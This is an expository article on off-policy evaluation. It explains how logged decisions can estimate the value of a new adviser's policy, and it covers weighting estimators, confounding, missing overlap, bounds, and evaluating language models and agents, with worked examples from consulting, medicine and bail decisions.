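Off-policy evaluation can sometimes use records of past decisions to estimate how a different adviser's recommendations would have turned out. Payment schemes can encourage honest advice, but a firm can't use them to find this out. *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) explains why websites like off-policy evaluation. A live test of a bad policy annoys users, and every test takes up a share of the traffic, but one log can be used to evaluate any number of new policies.

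### Four estimates from one log

Each record in the log needs a situation *X*, an action *A*, the propensity *e* of that action under the logging policy, and an outcome *Y*. Suppose the consultancy has been assigning its mid-sized clients by lot, with nine in ten going to Poland and one in ten to Spain. Out of 1,000 clients, 100 went to Spain, and 70 of those made a profit. The target policy π is again to send every mid-sized client to Spain ("always Spain"), and its value is the share of clients who would make a profit there.

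One approach is to build a model *q̂*(*x*, *a*) that predicts the outcome of each action in each situation, and then average its predictions for the actions the target policy would take:

*V̂* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Σₐ π(*a* | *X*ᵢ) *q̂*(*X*ᵢ, *a*).

This outcome-model estimator, or direct method, needs accurate predictions for the target policy's actions, which often have the fewest records. If the model predicts a 0.60 chance of a profit in Spain, the estimate is 0.60, even if that prediction is wrong. More records won't necessarily correct the error, because the model may have the wrong form.

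Inverse-propensity weighting needs no model. It averages the recorded outcomes after multiplying each by a weight:

*V̂* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*Y*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = π(*A*ᵢ | *X*ᵢ) / *e*ᵢ.

Clients who went to Spain get a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, so each represents ten clients, and the others get zero. The estimate is therefore 70 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.70. It is right on average if the propensities are correct and overlap holds. An action with propensity *e* appears in the log with probability *e* and gets weight π/*e*, so *e* cancels, as it does in the weighted scores that give forecasters an incentive to report honestly.

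The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.081, compared with 0.014 for a direct trial that sent 1,000 clients to Spain. Part of the extra noise comes from chance variation in how many clients draw Spain by lot. If 110 clients had drawn Spain and 70% of them had made a profit, the estimate would have risen to 0.77.

The self-normalised form corrects for this by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of records:

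*V̂* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*Y*ᵢ / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ.

It gives 0.70 in both cases, with a standard error of about 0.046. The estimate can be slightly biased in small samples, but it always stays within the range of the recorded outcomes, whereas plain weighting can produce a success rate above 100%.

Nedelec, Le Roux and Perchet (2017), in *A comparative study of counterfactual estimators*, split the variance into noise in the outcomes and chance variation in which actions were logged. In the example, chance variation in the logged actions accounts for about two-thirds of the variance of plain weighting, and self-normalising removes nearly all of that part. Self-normalising would help much less if profits were rare. If only 1% of the clients in Spain made a profit, both methods would have a standard error of about 0.010.

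The doubly robust estimator starts with the outcome model and uses the weights to correct its errors:

*V̂* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [Σₐ π(*a* | *X*ᵢ) *q̂*(*X*ᵢ, *a*) + *w*ᵢ(*Y*ᵢ − *q̂*(*X*ᵢ, *A*ᵢ))].

Suppose the model predicts 0.60 for Spain, which would mean 60 profits among the 100 clients there. There were 70. Each of the ten extra profits has a weight of 10, so the correction is 100/1,000 = 0.10 and the estimate is 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.047.

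"Doubly robust" means the estimate is right on average if either the model or the propensities are right. The table shows what happens if the model wrongly predicts 0.60, if someone recorded the propensity of Spain as 0.20 instead of 0.10, or if both errors occur.

| Method | No errors | Wrong model | Wrong propensity | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
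| Weighting | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Self-normalised | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Doubly robust | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Self-normalising looks unbeatable here only because the propensity is wrong by the same factor for every client, which cancels. Errors that vary from client to client would not. The last entry follows from a general formula by Su and colleagues. For the doubly robust estimator, the bias is the average of

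(1 − true propensity / recorded propensity) × (model's prediction − true average),

which is 0.5 × (−0.10) = −0.05. Two small errors therefore produce a very small bias, but two large ones can still ruin the estimate.

### How much data is left after weighting?

A log of 1,000 records may contain far less information about the target policy than its size suggests. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

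(Σᵢ *w*ᵢ)² / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ².

The effective sample size for "always Spain" is 1,000² / (100 × 10²) = 100, the number of clients who went there. It would be 360 for a policy that sent half the clients to each country, because the Polish records would count too. If the consultancy had sent only 1% of its clients to Spain, the effective sample size for "always Spain" would be about 10.

Adding records can make an estimate worse. Agarwal and colleagues give an example with one record from each of two old policies. Every situation has a good action worth 10 and a bad one worth 1, and the target policy takes the good action 80% of the time. The first old policy took it 90% of the time and the second 20%. The weighted estimate has a variance of 64.27 with both records, but 4.27 without the record from the second policy. Dividing by the average propensity across both policies keeps both records and reduces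 the variance to about 12.4, which is still higher than with the second record discarded. Agarwal and colleagues also propose giving less weight to logs from policies that differ greatly from the target.

Another common remedy is to cap the weights. A cap of 5 would halve the weight of every client in Spain and reduce the estimate to 0.35. Capping reduces variance but adds bias, which can be worthwhile in large logs with a few enormous weights. Su and colleagues' estimator uses the outcome model's predictions to make up for the weight the cap removes. If the model predicts 0.60, the estimate is 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.65.

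Weighting past records cannot make up for missing overlap, which occurs when past decisions never chose a given action for some people. Tamano (2025) notes in *DOLCE* that this problem is common because medical guidelines rule out certain treatments and advertising systems never show some ads to some people.

### Which estimator is most accurate on real logs?

Researchers can check an estimator only if they know the target policy's true value. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Policy Evaluation*, Saito, Udagawa and colleagues (2021) used two sets of real logs from companies that had run several policies. They estimated each policy's results from the records of the others and compared the estimates with its actual results.

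The first set came from a fashion website that recommended items from a list of 80. One policy chose items at random, and the other learned from users' clicks. The second set came from an experiment that randomly assigned 39,687 users of an online shopping platform to three policies for handing out coupons. The table gives each method's mean squared error as a multiple of the lowest in its column.

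| Method | Clicks, 30,000 records | Clicks, 300,000 records | Coupons, use of content | Coupons, revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | 1.00 | 10.77 | 8.70 | 1.29 |
| Weighting with a cap | 1.02 | 1.00 | 29.45 | 19.00 |
| Self-normalised | 1.02 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Doubly robust with a cap | 1.04 | 2.48 | 8.16 | 1.44 |

With 30,000 records, the methods were about equally accurate on average, but the outcome model had the smallest errors in the worst 30% of trials. With 300,000 records, it was the least accurate. More data reduces the noise in a weighted estimate but doesn't remove a model's bias.

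Capped weighting was the best method on the large click log and by far the worst on the coupon data. Saito and colleagues attribute the poor coupon result to the small number of users and to policies that almost always made the same choice, which left some actions with a tiny probability of being chosen. The doubly robust method has theoretical advantages but was never the most accurate of the four.

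A firm with only its own log can't run this comparison, because measuring an estimator's error requires knowing the policy's true value. The coupon platform could run it only because it had tried three policies at once. *GrowthHacker* (2025) automates some of the work by having language-model agents rewrite the evaluation code, but this doesn't remove the need for the true value.

### What the decision makers saw and the log left out

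The calculations so far assume that the consultancy drew lots. People usually choose for reasons, and some of those reasons are not recorded in the log. For example, a doctor may give a stronger drug because a patient looks sicker than the test results suggest. This unrecorded severity is a confounder, because it affects both the doctor's choice and the patient's chance of survival.

Suppose that 200 of the consultancy's 1,000 clients have managers who speak Spanish, which the log doesn't record. Spain would be profitable for 90% of those clients and 50% of the others, so "always Spain" is worth 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. The consultants know which managers speak Spanish, and they send 80 of those 200 clients to Spain but only 20 of the other 800. Of the 100 clients sent to Spain, 72 + 10 = 82 make a profit.

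In the log, one client in ten again went to Spain, so weighting gives an estimate of 0.82. An outcome model fitted to the log and the doubly robust combination also give 0.82. The effective sample size is still 100, and the problem can't be detected from the log. A log 100 times as large would give the same wrong estimate with a much smaller standard error.

If the log recorded who spoke Spanish, the weights would be 2.5 for the Spanish speakers and 40 for the others. The estimate would be (72 × 2.5 + 10 × 40) / 1,000 = 0.58, which is correct. The safest logs therefore come from software that chooses using only recorded information and saves the probability of each choice. When people made the choices, an analyst has to argue that the log contains everything important that they knew.

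Logs of AI use have the same problem when users choose the model. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes short summaries, picks a model known for them and then rates it highly. The model's average rating therefore partly reflects who uses it.

The proposed remedy combines a small experiment with replay. The experiment assigns models to users at random and collects ratings, which show how people rate a given text. The analyst then runs every model on the same stored prompts and uses the experiment's results to estimate how people would rate the new outputs. The large log of models users chose themselves can make the estimates less noisy, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The method covers single exchanges in which a user's unrecorded traits don't affect what the model writes. In a long conversation, those traits would affect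 the later answers through the user's replies.

Jin and Syrgkanis tested this on 20 models' summaries of 48 news articles, with simulated users and choices. They measured how much quality users would lose, on a scale from 0 to 1, by following the resulting recommendations. With 20 randomised ratings, the experiment alone led to a loss of 0.0170. Combining it with 2,000 logged ratings reduced the loss to 0.0128. With 200 randomised ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121. The uncorrected log alone also led to a loss of 0.0128, so the simulated confounding did little harm to the recommendations. The test is better evidence of how many randomised ratings are enough than of how well the method removes a serious bias.

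### Why long sequences of decisions are worse

Many kinds of advice involve a series of decisions, such as how to treat a patient over several days. The outcome depends on all of them, so the weight for a record is the product of the weights for each step:

*w* = Π*ₜ* π(*A*ₜ | *H*ₜ) / π₀(*A*ₜ | *H*ₜ),

where π₀ is the logging policy and *H*ₜ is everything recorded up to step *t*.

Suppose the old policy made 20 choices for each patient, flipping a coin between two actions each time. A fixed target policy would match all 20 choices in about one record in a million (1 in 2²⁰). A log of a million patients would contain about one useful record, with a weight of about a million. The problem is milder if the policies are similar, but it still grows with the number of steps. If the old policy takes the target's action 90% of the time at each step, 12% of records match after 20 steps and 0.5% after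 50.

An outcome model avoids these products, but it has to predict how each action changes the next situation as well as the final result. After a small error at one step, the next prediction starts from the wrong situation, and the errors can build up.

In a well-known medical example, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, Komorowski and colleagues (2018) described an "AI Clinician" for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They trained it on about 17,000 intensive care admissions and tested it on about 79,000 from other American hospitals. Every four hours, it recommended one of 25 dose combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. Using self-normalised weighting, they estimated that its policy had a higher value than the doctors' own. They also found that mortality was lowest among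 patients who had received doses close to the recommended ones.

Both findings are weaker than they sound. A patient followed for 72 hours has 18 treatment decisions. If doctors had an even chance of choosing the recommended combination each time, all 18 decisions would match for about one patient in 262,000, and the test data has fewer than a third that many patients. Shorter stays and more frequent agreement with the recommendations would make full matches more likely, but a small minority of patients could still dominate the estimate.

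The lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the recommendation could be due to confounding. Suppose 800 mildly ill patients receive low doses and 5% of them die, while 200 severely ill patients receive high doses and 40% die. A rule that recommends low doses for everyone would look excellent, because mortality is 5% among patients whose treatment matched it and 40% among the rest. But following the rule could kill many of the severely ill patients.

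Earlier in 2018, Gottesman and colleagues had warned in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, which uses sepsis as its main example, that noisy estimates, poor summaries of a patient's history and confounding in informal comparisons can all make a treatment policy look better than it is. In 2019, Jeter and colleagues examined the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned an optimal strategy. The records could not establish that its advice was better than the doctors' decisions, but none of this shows that the advice was harmful.

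### Language models and AI agents

Most of the promising recent methods for language models avoid weighting whole responses by their probabilities. A response of several hundred words is itself a long sequence of choices, so even a single response can have an extreme weight.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, compared 13 estimators on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare AI models. They wanted to rank five versions of an assistant, including one designed to be unhelpful. With ordinary weights, the effective sample size was below 1% of the log in the worst cases. Smoothing the weights raised it above 80%, but the estimates still ranked only 47% of the pairs of versions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

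Their explanation is that effective sample size measures how evenly the weights are spread, not whether the log contains the right kind of response. Nearly equal weights on mostly irrelevant records therefore produce a high effective sample size and a poor estimate. For versions that differed meaningfully from the old one, only 19% to 49% of the logged responses fell in the range containing 90% of the new version's typical responses. The probabilities were also unreliable. For a copy of the original assistant, the effective sample size should have been 100% of the log but was 26%.

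A different method ranked 94% of the pairs correctly. Landesberg and Narayan had each version write new answers to the prompts, graded them with a cheap AI judge, and corrected the judge's scores using a small set of more expensive labels. Adding weighted records from the log, as the doubly robust method does, did not improve the results. When they checked the correction separately for each version, they found that it overrated the unhelpful one by 0.31. The expensive labels came from GPT-5, so the 94% measures agreement with GPT-5 rather than with users.

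This works because another answer is easy to generate and a judge can grade it by reading it. It is less useful for advice whose value depends on later events. A firm can ask a new AI adviser which market it would have recommended three years ago, but a judge can't tell from the reply how much profit the firm would have made there.

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) also uses AI judges to score the new model's answers, but corrects the scores with human ratings of an older model's answers. Ratings count for more if the older answers are close in meaning to the new ones. The method therefore doesn't need the probability of any answer, but it assumes that the judges make similar errors on similar answers.

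Xiang and colleagues tested their method by estimating how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to those of other models. Its estimates were off by 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 8.8 for the doubly robust estimator and 41 for plain weighting. Correcting the judges' average error without weights left an error of 8.6 points, so conventional weights did not improve accuracy. When they replaced their measure of meaning with word counts, their method was still at least as good as the doubly robust estimator in three of four comparisons.

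AI agents that browse websites or carry out tasks present both difficulties, because they produce text at every step and each step changes what they see next. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on an old agent's records and let the new agent act inside it. They tested it on question answering, science tasks, household tasks and online shopping. The weights for whole records spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

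Liu and colleagues compared each method's estimated ranking of agents with their ranking in the real test environments, using a correlation that is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. Over six comparisons, the simulator averaged 0.82, the doubly robust estimator −0.15 and plain weighting −0.61. Self-normalised weighting averaged 0.48, but they attribute some of its high scores to ties that arose when weights became too small for the computer to represent.

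The simulator's result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Five of the six comparisons ranked only five versions of one agent, which took 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their actions at random. Ranking these versions is easier than choosing between two good agents, because an agent gets worse as its actions become more random. The sixth comparison included two different agents, each in five versions, and the correlation was 0.81. The correlations measure only the order of the agents, so they don't show whether the simulator can predict how often an agent will succeed.

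## What can be learned when the adviser is always followed?

Off-policy evaluation needs overlap, which disappears when everyone follows the adviser. Suppose an adviser recommends Poland to 1,000 firms. If 80% comply, the outcomes of the 200 that go to Spain instead show how Spain suits firms like these. If 98% comply, only 20 firms go to Spain, and if all comply, none do. The firms may be right to trust the adviser, but if Spain later becomes the better choice, nobody will be able to tell from the records.

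In a deterministic log, the same situation always leads to the same action. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) treats this as the extreme case of missing overlap. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) describes weighting in this case as "unidentified rather than merely noisy".

The usual estimators may show no sign of this. Suppose a consultancy's software scores 1,000 firms from 0 to 100, with the firms spread evenly over the scores. It recommends Spain to firms scoring 80 or more and Poland to the rest, and every firm complies. Of the 200 firms in Spain, 60% make a profit, and of the 800 in Poland, 70% do. Neither rate varies with score. The value of the software's policy, meaning the overall share of firms that make a profit, is 0.68.

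To estimate the value of "always Spain", plain weighting gives each firm in Spain a weight of one, because its propensity was one, and the result is 120/1,000 = 0.12. Self-normalising divides by the sum of the weights instead, which gives 120/200 = 0.60. The effective sample size is 200, which looks adequate. The only sign of a problem is that the weights add up to 200 when they should add up to about 1,000.

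### Worst-case bounds

Partial identification gives a range instead of a single estimate. In the example, 120 firms are known to make a profit in Spain. If the 800 firms that went to Poland had gone to Spain instead, anywhere from none to all of them might have made a profit, so the value of "always Spain" lies between 120/1,000 = 0.12 and 920/1,000 = 0.92. That is between 0.56 worse and 0.24 better than the software's policy.

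Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, trace bounds of this kind to a 1990 paper by Charles Manski. The width of the range is

share of cases without overlap × (highest possible outcome − lowest possible outcome),

which is 0.8 × 1 here and would be the same with a million firms. The calculation needs known limits on the outcome. A success rate has them, but for profits in dollars someone would have to choose them.

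### How much does similarity between cases help?

A firm that scores 79 would probably do about as well in Spain as one that scores 80. Khan and colleagues turn this intuition into an assumption that the average outcome of an action changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance between two situations. For a situation *x* where the log lacks the action, the lowest possible average outcome is then

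max over *j* of [*q̂*(*xⱼ*) − *L* × distance(*x*, *xⱼ*)],

where the *xⱼ* are the situations in which the log contains the action and *q̂* is its estimated average outcome there. The highest possible value is the minimum of the same expression with a plus sign.

In the example, a firm that scores 60 is 20 points from the nearest firms in Spain. If the success rate can change by at most 0.5 percentage points per point of score, this firm's chance in Spain is between 50% and 70%. Averaging over all the firms gives these ranges:

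| Largest change in success rate per point of score | Value of "always Spain" |
|---|---|
| 0.2 percentage points | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 0.44 to 0.76 |
| 1 percentage point | 0.30 to 0.84 |
| No limit | 0.12 to 0.92 |

The software's policy is worth 0.68, and only the strictest limit in the table is enough to show that "always Spain" is worse. The conclusion holds for any limit below 0.25 points. Khan and colleagues recommend working out how much smoothness a conclusion requires, as here, and then asking whether that much is plausible.

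The records can show that a limit is too strict but not that it is loose enough, because outcomes may change faster where nobody has tried the action. Even detecting a limit that is too strict can take a lot of data. In a test on a standard yeast data set, Khan and colleagues found that a limit of *L* = 2 was compatible with the estimated outcomes in 99.5% of samples of 5,000 records, but in only 10.6% of samples of 10,000. Limits of 3 or more passed, and with 10,000 records the resulting ranges contained the true value (to within 0.01) at least about 97% of the time. But a limit of 5 assumes very little, since it lets the success rate go from 0% to 100% between two cases that differ by a fifth of the range of one variable.

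Khan and colleagues' second test used an hour of data from 2009, when Yahoo's front page showed users randomly chosen articles. They discarded records to imitate a policy that showed only promising articles to users who seemed unlikely to click, then estimated click rates for policies that restricted fewer users. Overlap was missing for between 4.3% and 16.8% of users, and with *L* = 1 the ranges were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the worst-case bounds. An outcome model used without bounds overestimated the click rates. This problem is easier than "always Spain", where overlap is missing for 80% of the firms.

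We could also assume that firms with lower scores do no better in Spain than firms with higher scores. The value of "always Spain" then can't exceed 0.60, so the software's policy is better. But this assumes that the software ranks firms correctly, which is part of what the evaluation was supposed to test.

### What if people override the adviser in most kinds of case?

Worst-case bounds are more useful when people always follow the advice in only a few situations. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, use a standard estimate of the average difference between two actions for cases where both have a reasonable propensity. For cases where one action's propensity is at or below a cut-off, they assume the worst and then the best about that action's outcomes, which gives a range for the overall average. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the width of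 this range equals the share of cases handled this way. If people always follow the advice in 10% of cases, the range is 0.1 wide, plus sampling error. If they always follow it everywhere, the width is 1, as in the example, where the average effect of choosing Spain over Poland could be anything from −0.64 to 0.36.

Susmann and colleagues applied the method to 5,735 hospital patients, 2,184 of whom had a tube inserted into the right side of the heart to monitor it. For a few patients, the 72 recorded variables predicted the doctors' choice almost perfectly. These patients received enormous weights, which made the standard doubly robust interval so wide, from −1 to 1, that it was useless. Moving these patients into the worst-case group gave an interval of −0.10 to −0.03, meaning that the procedure lowered the 30-day survival rate by 3 to 10 percentage points. The bounds allow for missing overlap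 but not for confounding.

### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

Even a deterministic adviser gives different advice to some very similar cases. Firms that score 79 and 81 are nearly alike, but the software sends only the higher-scoring ones to Spain. Success rates of 70% just below the threshold of 80 and 60% just above it suggest that firms near the threshold are about 10 percentage points less likely to succeed in Spain, provided that nothing else changes at that score.

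Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, extend this idea to rules with many variables. For each case, they calculate how often the rule would choose each action if the details were slightly different. If more than one action comes up, the case is near a boundary and they include it in the comparison. When the rule is too complicated to analyse directly, they run it on many random variations of the case. An analyst could do the same with an AI adviser by slightly changing the details of a case and checking whether the advice changes.

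They tested the method on data from Mercari, an online marketplace that offered coupons to new customers who had not yet bought anything. A model predicted how much a coupon would affect each customer, and the company's rule selected the top 80%. The selected customers spent less than the others, by 17% of average spending. Near the threshold, however, being selected raised spending by an estimated 35% to 92% of the average, depending on how narrowly "near" was defined. The rule had apparently selected people who were unlikely to buy much anyway.

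The 35% figure came from the narrowest comparison, which used only 2,758 of the 89,486 customers. Its standard error was 59 points, so by itself it doesn't rule out a harmful effect. Wider comparisons were more precise but included less similar customers. Narita and colleagues estimated that each extra dollar spent on coupons would bring in $80 to $134 of sales, well above the $10 that Mercari needed to break even.

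The method can evaluate policies far from the threshold only under the assumption that the coupon has the same average effect on every kind of customer. This is hard to accept here, because Mercari's rule is meant to pick the customers whom a coupon affects most. Without the assumption, the results support offering coupons to slightly more people, but not to everyone. In a simulation with a deterministic log, the method's typical error was about a sixth of an outcome model's, but the simulated effects were constant and the outcome model had the wrong form.

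Different advisers may also have different thresholds. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) combines logs from several domains, such as countries or hospitals, to evaluate actions that never appear in the local log. One hospital's rule may prescribe a drug that another's withholds from similar patients. The comparison depends on the assumption that results in one hospital carry over to the other.

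### Changing a rule only where it is safe

A decision maker can sometimes improve a rule without knowing exactly what the alternatives are worth. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) choose the policy with the best worst-case value. The existing rule's value is known from the records, so the method departs from that rule only where the alternative would do at least as well even in the worst case.

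Suppose success rates in the example can change by at most 1 percentage point per point of score. Firms that score 85 went to Spain, where 60% succeeded. Poland's success rate just below 80 is 70%, so at 85 it is at least 65%, and moving these firms to Poland is safe. At 95 it could be as low as 55%, so firms with that score still go to Spain. The safe policy raises the threshold from 80 to 90. This moves 100 firms to Poland and makes at least five more firms profitable on average. It moves no firms from Poland to Spain, because Spain's lowest possible success rate is always below Poland's 70%.

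If the smoothness assumption is true, the new rule can't be worse on average than the old one, apart from sampling error. But the method may miss improvements that it can't guarantee. In one of Ben-Michael and colleagues' constructed examples, the new rule raised the average outcome by 2.5%, while the best possible rule would have raised it by 4.2%.

Researchers applied the method to 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a points system advises judges on whether to release people before trial. The system flags a risk of violent crime if someone has at least 4 points out of 6. A trial had randomised whether the judge saw the advice, but the advice always followed the formula, so everyone in the trial with 5 points was flagged.

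The estimated effect of showing judges an unflagged report hardly varied with the number of points, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could extend the estimate to people with more points. The effect of a flag jumped between 5 and 6 points, so they could not draw useful conclusions about flagging people with fewer than 4. The evidence could therefore support only a more lenient threshold.

The safe threshold depends on how bad a new violent offence is compared with a flag. If the offence is between 1 and 11 times as bad, the safe threshold is 6, which would remove 95% of the flags. Even in the worst case, the benefit of fewer flags would outweigh the harm from additional offences. If the offence is at least 11 times as bad, the threshold stays at 4. The calculation allowed for sampling error at only the 80% confidence level.

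Ben-Michael and colleagues also examined the system's recommendation on whether to require cash bail or release people on a signed bond. The effects were small and uncertain, and the safe policy was to keep the existing rule.

*Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2024) studies a scoring system that the US military used in the Vietnam War. The system combined 169 indicators into a security score from 1 to 5 for each region, and air force commanders used the scores when choosing targets. Regions just below a score threshold were more likely to be bombed than regions just above it. The paper cites an earlier comparison of such regions by Dell and Querubin, who found that the bombing increased insurgent activity and reduced civic engagement.

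Jia and colleagues asked whether the military could have improved the scores with data it had at the time. They used records from late 1969 on 1,954 regions, 1,024 of which commanders had targeted. They measured outcomes using data on safety, economic conditions and civic life from January 1970. They estimated how a different score would have affected each region, then looked for the scoring tables with the best expected results, while capping the expected share of regions that would be worse off than under the original scores.

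The revised tables rated most regions as more secure and gave more weight to social and economic conditions and less to military ones. This suggests the original system was too pessimistic and relied too much on military indicators. The direction of the change agrees with Dell and Querubin's threshold comparison, which is the stronger evidence. The details depend on prior assumptions about how effects vary between regions, because regions with the same indicators always received the same score. The main findings were similar under different smoothness assumptions, but no commander used the revised scores.

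Caution can also improve the average result. In Jia and colleagues' simulations with small or noisy samples, a moderate cap on risk led to better policies than no cap, because it stopped the method from reacting to noise.

### Asking an easier question

When overlap is missing, an analyst could also evaluate a less ambitious policy, such as doubling each firm's odds of going to Spain instead of sending every firm there. A firm with a propensity of 0.10 would then have one of about 0.18. This incremental policy needs no overlap assumption because a propensity of zero stays at zero. But it doesn't help when everyone follows a deterministic adviser, because every propensity is then zero or one and doubling the odds changes nothing.

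A modified treatment policy starts from what each person would have received and changes it by a fixed rule. In *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026) give the example of cutting everyone's exposure to pesticides by 20%. Even this cut can produce combinations of exposures that nobody in the data has. Some researchers apply the cut only where the data contain similar people, but Koo and colleagues object that this "moves the goalposts". They keep the original policy and use a smoothness assumption to bound its results. When they reanalysed data on pesticides and high blood pressure in mothers, the protective associations found by standard methods disappeared if outcomes could vary even modestly outside the region that the data cover well.

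Susmann and colleagues likewise suggest reporting results for the cases with overlap alongside bounds for everyone. But the easier question is sometimes the right one. For example, a firm considering only a slightly lower threshold for Spain doesn't need to know what would happen if every client went there.

### Keeping some variation

The most reliable solution is to plan in advance to depart from the advice some of the time. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that when the policy to be evaluated later is unknown, every action needs some chance of being chosen, and choosing uniformly at random gives the best worst-case accuracy for weighting. That would mean ignoring the adviser most of the time. A decision maker who has some knowledge of which options are promising can randomise much less.

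Suppose that a decision maker departs from the advice at random in 2% of cases and that the recommended action succeeds 70% of the time. The table shows how many cases a standard test would need to detect a worse alternative at the 5% significance level with 80% power.

| Alternative's success rate | Departures needed | Total cases at a 2% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2,500 |
| 60% | 192 | 9,600 |
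| 65% | 728 | 36,400 |

In the middle row, the departures would result in about 19 fewer successes over 9,600 cases. A busy hospital or an online service could collect that many cases, but a firm that enters one new market a year could not. The figures are for one kind of case, so learning separately about ten kinds would take ten times as many cases.

Departing from the advice does the least harm when the adviser rates two options almost equally. If a tenth of cases are near-ties and a coin toss decides them, 5% of all decisions will depart from the advice. If one option succeeds 70% of the time and the other 60%, about 710 near-ties, or 7,100 cases in total, would be enough to detect the difference. However, the results apply only to near-ties, so they don't show whether the adviser is wrong when it is confident. For those cases, the decision maker may only be able to put bounds on how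 well the rejected option would have done.

Staggered adoption is another source of variation. If a company's offices start using an adviser at different times, in an order drawn by lot, some will still be deciding the old way while others follow the advice. Comparing them provides evidence only where the old practice and the adviser disagree. Replacing one version of an AI adviser with another can also create variation, because the two versions will sometimes give different advice in the same situation. But comparing the versions can mislead if conditions changed between them.

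Organisations can also record every case in which someone overrides the advice. A 2% override rate produces as many departures as a 2% random rate, but people usually override for a reason, so confounding is again a risk. Before the outcome is known, they should write down what they noticed, so that an analyst can compare the case with others that showed the same signs but in which people followed the advice.

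## What does randomising access to the advice reveal?

Departing from good advice at random means sometimes taking an option that looks worse. A decision maker can avoid this by randomising access to the advice instead. A computer shows the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases, and in the rest people decide as they did before they had an adviser.

Suppose 2,000 firms are choosing whether to enter Poland or Spain, and half of them, chosen at random, see a consultant's recommendation. Those firms earn $4.3 million on average, and the others earn $4.0 million. Nobody knows what any firm would have earned in the other market, but random assignment makes the two groups similar on average. Access to the recommendation was therefore worth about $0.3 million per firm, though chance could account for some of the difference.

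Obeying the consultant could be worth much more or much less. Suppose the consultant disagrees with 40% of the firms, and a quarter of those change their minds and gain $3 million each, which accounts for the $0.3 million. If the firms that refused would have gained as much, obedience would be worth $1.2 million per firm. But they may have refused because they knew something the consultant didn't. If D(1) and D(0) are the decisions with and without the advice, and A is the recommended action, then

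value of access = E[Y(D(1))] − E[Y(D(0))]

value of obedience = E[Y(A)] − E[Y(D(0))].

The trial measures only the first.

### Errors that nobody can count

Comparing average outcomes works when the goal is profit, but not when evaluating judges' decisions, because judges could prevent most new crime before trial by locking everyone up. A fair test has to count unnecessary harshness as well as crimes. The Dane County trial mentioned earlier, which randomised whether judges saw a risk score, was designed to do this. Judges there either release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demand cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment recommends one or the other, based on age and nine facts about criminal history.

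*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* defines a false negative as a signature bond followed by a new crime, and a false positive as cash bail for someone who would not have committed a crime on a signature bond. Analysts can't count the false positives because the data don't show what people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. This is the selective labels problem. Analysts can't safely infer the missing outcomes from the people who did get signature bonds, because judges probably thought those people were less risky.

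Slides for a 2025 talk on *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* give these counts from the trial:

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 | 202 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 | 503 |
| Cash bail | 238 | 243 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

Without the score, the judges' error rate could be anywhere from 22.4%, if everyone given cash bail would have committed a crime, to 47.6%, if none would have. The range with the score is almost the same, but the trial can show how much the score changed the error rate.

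Let D be 1 for cash bail and 0 for a signature bond, and let Y(0) be 1 if the person would commit a new crime on a signature bond. The error rate is

P(D=0, Y(0)=1) + P(D=1, Y(0)=0).

The second term equals everyone given cash bail, minus those among them who would have committed a crime:

P(D=1, Y(0)=0) = P(D=1) − [P(Y(0)=1) − P(D=0, Y(0)=1)].

For people on signature bonds, the observed outcome Y is Y(0), so the error rate becomes

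2P(D=0, Y=1) + P(D=1) − P(Y(0)=1).

The first two terms come from the table. The last is the share of all arrested people who would commit a crime on a signature bond. Nobody knows this share, but the lottery makes it the same in both arms on average, so it cancels when we subtract one error rate from the other.

The first two terms add up to 0.6999 without the score and 0.6825 with it. If 40% of people would commit a crime on a signature bond, the error rates are 29.99% and 28.25%. If the share is 30%, they are 39.99% and 38.25%. In both cases, the error rate is 1.74 percentage points lower with the score.

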